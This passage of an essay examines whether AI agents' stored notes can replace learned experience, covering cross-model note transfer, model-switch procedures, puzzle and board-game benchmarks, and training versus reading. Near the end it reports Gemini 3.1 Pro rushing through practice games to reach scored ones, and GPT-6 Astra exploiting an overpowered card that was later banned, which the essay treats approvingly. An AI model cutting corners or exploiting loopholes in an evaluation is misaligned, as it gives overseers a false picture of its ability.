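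Every model that read another model's notes did at least slightly better than it did with none. In the case closest to an upgrade, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points from the notes of the weaker Mistral Large, but it gained much more from its own. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own.

Most of this difference comes from how much each store contained. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without notes, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet never solved without notes. On these tasks, Mistral's success rate rose from zero to about 31% with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose from zero to about 32% with Mistral's, although seven tasks are too few to make the second figure reliable.

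Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. They also tested each model on the same tasks that the notes came from, though with new simulated conversations, so a successor would probably gain less on new work. Some of the small differences in the coding study may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found that general advice, such as how to inspect and check code, transferred better than records of exact commands. But they took the notes from unrelated benchmarks, so details of a particular project were unlikely to help.

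Stronger models may gain less from notes that other models wrote. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters gained about 1.3 points on each of two tests of reasoning about images when given other models' memories, and scored higher than it did with its own. Larger models gained nothing or got slightly worse.

*MemCollab* (2026) offers an explanation for such losses. It models a trajectory as

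τ = f(s, b)

where s is the structure of the task and b is the bias of the agent that did it, such as its stylistic preferences and shortcuts. A lesson drawn from one model's run may preserve some of b, which is of no use to a model with different shortcuts. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab's finding that a model can do worse with another's notes than with none. MemCollab's remedy is to compare a better and a worse trajectory for the same task and keep what separates success from failure.

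Notes also leave out what their writer does without a reminder, much as a veteran employee's manual may omit a step that every veteran takes for granted. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on robot tasks, and other models improved when they read the notes unchanged. But GPT-6 Astra always closed the robot's gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never wrote this down, and the other models did not pick up the habit from its notes. A firm that moves from a strong model to a cheaper one could have the same problem.

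### Missing facts and changed readings

Goyal and Ray tried to separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the reader. They invented 48 work histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small and old, condensed each history into notes, and each then answered from its own notes and from the other's. Their measure of what survives a switch from model A to model B is, in simplified form:

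retained performance = (B's accuracy with A's notes) / (B's accuracy with its own notes)

A value of 0.8 means the inherited notes help B 80% as much as its own notes do. Switching to the other model's notes raised one model's accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and lowered the other's by 13.3. When the models instead filled in fixed-form records, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, the switch changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

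Goyal and Ray conclude that free-text notes depend heavily on the model that wrote them. This may be more because Llama wrote poorer notes than because models read the same words differently. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%, so either model should do better with Qwen's notes. Goyal and Ray also traced 80% of the errors with notes to information lost when the notes were written. The experiment tested recall, so differences in how models interpret advice could matter more in actual work.

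A new model therefore starts much like an able recruit who has been given a predecessor's notebook. The inherited notes may be better than the ones the new model would have written, as they were for Mistral Large, or they may lack facts that nobody can now recover. Either way, the employer keeps more knowledge than a retiring clerk normally leaves behind.

### A procedure for changing models

A team can make the switch safer with a procedure that begins long before the new model arrives.

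1. Tag each note with the model that wrote it, the date and the runs it came from, and keep the logs of those runs.
2. Sort the notes into groups, with facts about the workplace separate from workarounds and from instructions about memory. Split notes that mix them.
3. Have the new model repeat a set of past tasks in a test environment, with and without each group.
4. Move groups that no longer help to an archive. Keep warnings about rare disasters, because a short test will probably never call for them.
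5. Let the new model correct and rewrite what remains, using the logs, and test the result before agents rely on it.

The third step needs to compare the new model's results with and without notes, rather than compare the new model with the old one. Suppose that with notes, the old model completed 80% of its tasks and the new one completes 90%. The team will be pleased, and may never find out that the new model would have completed 93% without them.

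A team that removes too much at once may be unable to tell which parts mattered. This happened to Anthropic's engineer, who first cut the harness back radically and also could not reproduce its earlier performance. Removing one component at a time worked better. With notes, a team can also leave out groups at random, as Pham and colleagues did.

*Opus 4.7 Behavioral Eval*, a post on the blog of an agent built with gptme, describes such a retest, comparing results on Opus 4.7 with and without individual lessons. Concrete lessons, such as using absolute file paths, still helped. Lessons about monitoring the operator seemed to do harm, but the post treats that result as unreliable because the sessions that used them were of a type that scores lower anyway. Repeating the same tasks with and without the lesson avoids this error.

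The logs matter most in the final step, when the notes are rewritten. Goyal and Ray had models repair inherited notes, aiming for 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. Repairs based on the notes alone failed in all 48 cases, while repairs based on the original history succeeded in 34 of 48 in one direction. Kumar found that strong models gain nothing from consolidated notes beyond what they get from the logs. This is another reason to keep the logs, since a later model may find things in them that the old one overlooked. Anthropic's dreaming feature can do the rewriting, and the customer can choose which supported model runs it, according to its documentation. The team can then compare the new store with the old one.

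The embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that the software can find relevant notes, needs a separate check. If a team replaces it, the software has to convert every stored text again. In Goyal and Ray's test, converting all the texts improved accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting half of them improved it by only 5. The half-converted index produced no error message, because the old and new versions of the model output lists of the same length.

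### The cost of testing every new model

The newest model in Anthropic's March 2026 article on harnesses was Opus 4.6. By early November, Anthropic's memory experiments included Opus 4.7, 5 and 5.5. That is a new Opus model about every two and a half months, or roughly 50 working days, not counting Anthropic's other models or its competitors'.

Pham and colleagues used 684 practice runs to estimate the effects of eight groups of lessons. A test of that size would cost $890 at about $1.30 per run, which is roughly what Claude Code tasks cost in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. If each failed task costs the firm $10 to put right, the test pays for itself if it prevents 89 failures before the next model arrives. An office whose agents do 200 tasks a day will complete 10,000 in that time, so it needs an improvement of 0.9 percentage points. An office that does 20 tasks a day needs an improvement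 of 9 points, which few changes to the notes would bring.

These figures leave out the staff time needed to prepare the tasks and check the results, which could easily cost more than the runs. The test can also detect only very harmful groups, so it would miss one that lowers the agent's score by a single point.

Waiting for the test results also delays any improvement from the new model. If the new model would raise the success rate by 5 percentage points, the larger office loses 10 successes for each day it waits. It could switch after a quick comparison of the new model with all the notes and with none, then test the separate groups of notes while the model is in use. The smaller office might do better to skip every second or third release, as long as its provider keeps the old model available.

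## Whether reading a lesson equals having learned it

The sixth premise is that reading a lesson is close enough to having learned it. This is plainly true of some lessons. A clerk who reads that a supplier always forgets the tax number can use that fact straight away. But someone who reads a description of how to calm an angry customer will probably not do it as well as a colleague with years of practice. Whether the premise holds depends on how much of a job is like calming the customer, and on whether a description helps a language model more than it helps a person.

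### Patel's saxophone students

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues against the premise from experience. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as broadly capable as a person.) He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rates them five out of ten at such tasks and complains that they don't improve, while his human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

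A child learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next, who tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practised. No student will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they become. Only the teacher learns anything, and Patel thinks people who keep rewriting prompts for a model are in the teacher's position. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

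The saxophone example applies only to beginners. A professional who joins a band can read that the second chorus skips the repeat and play it correctly the same evening. For many office tasks, a language model is more like the professional, because its training has already given it most of the skill. This fits Jayaram and colleagues' finding on AppWorld that notes mostly helped the agent finish tasks it had nearly completed without them.

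Another of Patel's examples partly counts against him. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the new versions, it made good suggestions for the next paragraph. The model lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. But the understanding came from text in its context, and software could have saved his rewritten paragraphs and loaded them next time. Patel expects summaries to lose this kind of detail. He has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. Such omissions are a serious problem in practice, though a better summary would have prevented this one.

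In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replies that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. This may be true of some of those limits, but a manager who had coached a new employee for a hundred hours without seeing any improvement would have good reason to complain.

A stronger reply is that models are getting better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how earlier models brought up stored notes where they didn't belong. In a test with an irrelevant note about an apple, Kimi K2.5 always mentioned the apple, while Claude ignored it. If this trend continues, the same file will become more useful with each new model. People can also read a file, correct it and give it to any number of agents. Patel himself expects AI to become far more powerful once its copies can pool what they learn, and a shared memory store already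 lets them do some of this.

### Puzzles that return in a new form

On most office tasks, it's hard to tell whether an agent has learned something or already knew it from training. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) avoids this problem by using puzzles that require no knowledge of any field. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The agent sees the puzzle's name and an input grid, and has to produce the output grid.

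The main series has 25 puzzles. Each appears eight times, mixed in with the others, and always with a new grid. An agent therefore can't reuse a saved answer, but it could solve the puzzle every time if it had saved the rule.

The agent has a feedback budget of 16 points for each attempt at a puzzle. Each wrong answer uses one point, as does each worked example of the rule, and the agent is limited to eight of each. If the agent fails, it loses all 16 points. An agent that asks for three examples, gives one wrong answer and then succeeds has used 4 points, or 25% of the budget.

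To measure learning, Lenton and colleagues compare the agent with the same agent after they have wiped its memory before every attempt:

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

U is the average share of the budget that the agent uses, and U₀ is the share it uses with its memory wiped. U* is the share it would use with perfect memory, if it used the usual amount the first time it met a puzzle and nothing afterwards. The denominator is the learnable budget, the most that any memory could save. Suppose an agent uses 40% of the budget without memory. If its first attempts use as much as its later ones, perfect memory would reduce this to 5%, because only one attempt in eight is the first. If the agent uses 26% with its actual memory, it has saved 14 of the 35 possible points, so L is 0.4.

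Lenton and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available harnesses, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They told the agent that puzzles would return and that it would lose points for receiving feedback, but left what to keep up to the agent and the harness. L ranged from −0.15 to 0.04, and none of the nine results was distinguishable from zero. A trivial program that saved the worked examples and showed them to the model again did better, with L between 0.19 and 0.28.

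The researchers then told the agent what to store. It had to write a program for each puzzle, check the program against the examples, save it, and run it when the puzzle returned. L rose to between 0.17 and 0.62. When they asked the agent only to save anything that might help, L ranged from −0.22 to 0.50. On a harder set of puzzles, L for Kimi K3.1 Pro also rose, from 0.04 when it chose what to store to 0.66 with the detailed instructions.

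Patel could fairly point out that people did part of the learning. The researchers knew that every puzzle had one fixed rule that a short program could express, which the agents failed to work out. But the researchers wrote their instructions once for all 25 puzzles, whereas Patel's teacher has to start again with every student. Agents also don't always fail without such instructions. In Anthropic's database test, Claude Opus 5 clearly benefited after being told only that it had a memory folder.

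### Practice at a board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published by the research group Epoch AI in July 2026, tested agents on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The tested part has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Agents played it 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of their games would count, and could take notes throughout. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no better after 30 games than at the start, and stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had reached.

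Much of the difficulty lay in managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck until the day ends. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player who moves at random. The agents also tried few different decks, although the best deck can score about twice as much as the worst.

This finding is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning by comparing an agent's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. Each score is the better of two games. By October 2026, practice gave Claude Opus 5.5 five more objectives in one setting, and other leading models two or three. In July, the gains had been zero or negative. Notes and automatic summaries of long sessions were the only plausible ways for an agent to carry anything from one game to the next, but Epoch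 AI did not switch off either one, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, 13 of whom finished. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile of a researcher who worked on the benchmark, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, which Epoch AI banned because it let players skip most of the tactics. An employer would probably be delighted with such a discovery. It is also an ideal lesson for a file, since one sentence about the card would give the next player most of the advantage.

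### Where the lesson gets lost

When an agent with notes fails to improve, it may have written down the wrong things, or the right notes may never have reached its context. Patel objects that some skills can't be put into text at all. Only this last problem would refute the premise, because developers can fix the other two without changing how models learn.

GPT-6 Luna often failed to save useful notes. Across 600 sessions in one harness, prime-agent, it saved nothing that lasted beyond a single session. Some of the harness's tools had failed to load, but the agent could still have saved notes directly. In another harness, hermes-agent, it kept mostly general advice about how to approach puzzles. The harness loaded this advice nearly every time the agent returned, but the agent gained nothing from reading it. Generality Labs, which audited the board game benchmark for Epoch AI, found that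 agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since found that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice, so this problem seems to be shrinking.

Other lessons were sound, but the agents didn't read them. Lorica's example of a framework that picked the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns comes from these experiments, with GLM-5.3 Flash running in prime-agent. The agent used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 returns and 23.7% on the others, where it did almost the same as with no memory. In a third harness, openclaw, GPT-6 Luna wrote dozens of notes when asked, but in 329 logged returns it opened a note named after the puzzle only once.

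To test whether some skill can't be written down, Lenton and colleagues compared notes with training. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and the teacher was GLM-5.3 Flash. In the training version, GLM wrote the reply it would have given at each point in Qwen's attempts, and the researchers trained Qwen to imitate those replies by adjusting its weights. In the other versions, Qwen read text instead, and its weights stayed the same. They then tested Qwen on new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had not seen.

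| What Qwen had | Budget saved on familiar puzzles | Budget saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Its own notes, with instructions on what to store | 3% | −1% |
| GLM's notes, with the same instructions for both models | 34% | −5% |
| GLM's notes and a letter of advice from GLM | 25% | −5% |
| All of GLM's saved files in every prompt | 64% | 2% |
| A page of general playing rules, with no notes | 16% | 9% |
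| Training on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

Each figure compares Qwen with a version that kept nothing between puzzles, and figures within five points of zero are at or near chance. On familiar puzzles, reading did as well as training when the model was given all the text. The rise from 34% to 64% shows how much Qwen had lost by not opening the right file.

The results on new puzzles support Patel. GLM wrote its letter to help with future puzzles, including unfamiliar ones, but the letter did not help. The page of playing rules did help, so text can convey some general skill. However, training Qwen to imitate the teacher, which had read the same page, saved about three times as much as giving Qwen the page.

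Some of the gain from training came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52, more than either earlier score, so it had also become better at the puzzles. The comparison between training and written files is uneven, since the training replies came to 21 million tokens, 162 times as much text as Qwen could read at once, and a few files could hardly contain all of that. Still, practising for years differs from reading a manual in much the same way, and most agents have the equivalent of a manual.

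GLM, a larger model, did not easily turn text into general skill either. The researchers gave it 131 small functions that make up the rules of the familiar puzzles. GLM used them in fewer than one in ten attempts and saved nothing on new puzzles. Its own notes did save about 8% on new puzzles over many repeated tests, a small but real effect.

Results with stronger models are more favourable to written memory. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied an agent that had to discover the rules of unfamiliar video games by playing them. Between calls to the model, it kept only its own files and a complete log of the game. In one run, Claude Opus 5 cleared all 183 levels. Opus 4.7 cleared 116 and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B between 34 and 42, though the runs also differed in other ways. Files and a log were evidently enough for a capable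 model to learn a game. However, the agent abandoned 74% of its scripts when it moved to a new level and usually wrote new ones, so much of its success depended on its ability to work things out again.

Some of what a model learns during a game may still get lost between calls. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Writing that reasoning down might have preserved it too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The model learns quickly within one session, as Patel saw when he wrote essays with one, but keeping what it learned for the next session is harder.

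### The components of tenure

A file works best for facts about the firm. The clerk's knowledge of who forgets the tax number fits in a sentence, and a model that reads the sentence can use it as well as the clerk does. The main limit is that an agent can record only what it has seen or heard.

A file also conveys procedures well, especially when the agent stores them as programs. The agent can run a program against past records, which exposes mistakes that would go unnoticed in a written rule. In the game experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the most harmful error was a fixed value inside a script, such as a number that was right on one level and wrong on the next. The agent fixed this by making the script get the value each time it ran. A payment script should likewise look up the bank's cutoff time instead of containing it.

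The premise is weakest for practised skill. The base model brings much of the general skill of a trade, as an experienced outsider would, but not the part that Patel's editors learned by working for him. Notes can convey some of that part to the strongest models, as Opus 5.5's gains from practice suggest, but the puzzle experiments show that training conveys more. A firm could train a model on its own runs. Lenton and colleagues did so for about $1,250, not counting the cost of running the student, and needed a stronger model as a teacher. Two other training methods did not work reliably. Like notes, trained weights are a file that a firm can copy, but nobody can read the weights to find a mistaken lesson, and they fit only the model they were made for. When the firm replaces that model, it can give its notes to the next one but has to repeat the training.

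An agent's file can record that Maria in purchasing handles urgent orders and prefers a phone call, but it can't make her willing to help, which depends on what she remembers of the person calling. The hospital studies suggest that these relationships matter, since wards lost more than individual skill when experienced nurses left. Maria may well come to know an agent's habits and work smoothly with it, but that knowledge is hers rather than the agent's, and some of it will be wrong after the next model upgrade.

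Trust also has to come from other people. An employer can keep a record of an agent's work, but should not rely on the agent's own account of how well it did. Agents can build up a record faster than people can. If an agent makes 1,000 payments without a serious mistake, its employer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes on payments of that kind is below about 0.3%. An agent making 200 payments a day would reach 1,000 in one working week, while a clerk making ten a day would need about five months. The record applies to a particular model with particular notes, so a change to either weakens it. It also provides little evidence of how the agent would handle rare events.

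Veterans are good partly because people who were bad at the job have left. No file can contain this selection, so a newcomer cannot acquire it by reading. An employer can, however, apply selection to agents by testing several models or playbooks and keeping the best. Pham and colleagues gained 11 points on average by choosing among three playbooks and no playbook. The benefit came from the testing, so it belongs to the institution that does it.

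The institution also remains responsible for incentives. The prospect of higher pay later can keep a clerk working hard, but writing that promise in an agent's notes would not give the agent a career to protect. Agents can still cut corners. In Epoch AI's board game experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four of its practice games as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted, giving up chances to learn before its results mattered. Deferred pay can't fix this, so a firm has to check the work, change the instructions, or choose a model that makes better use of its practice.
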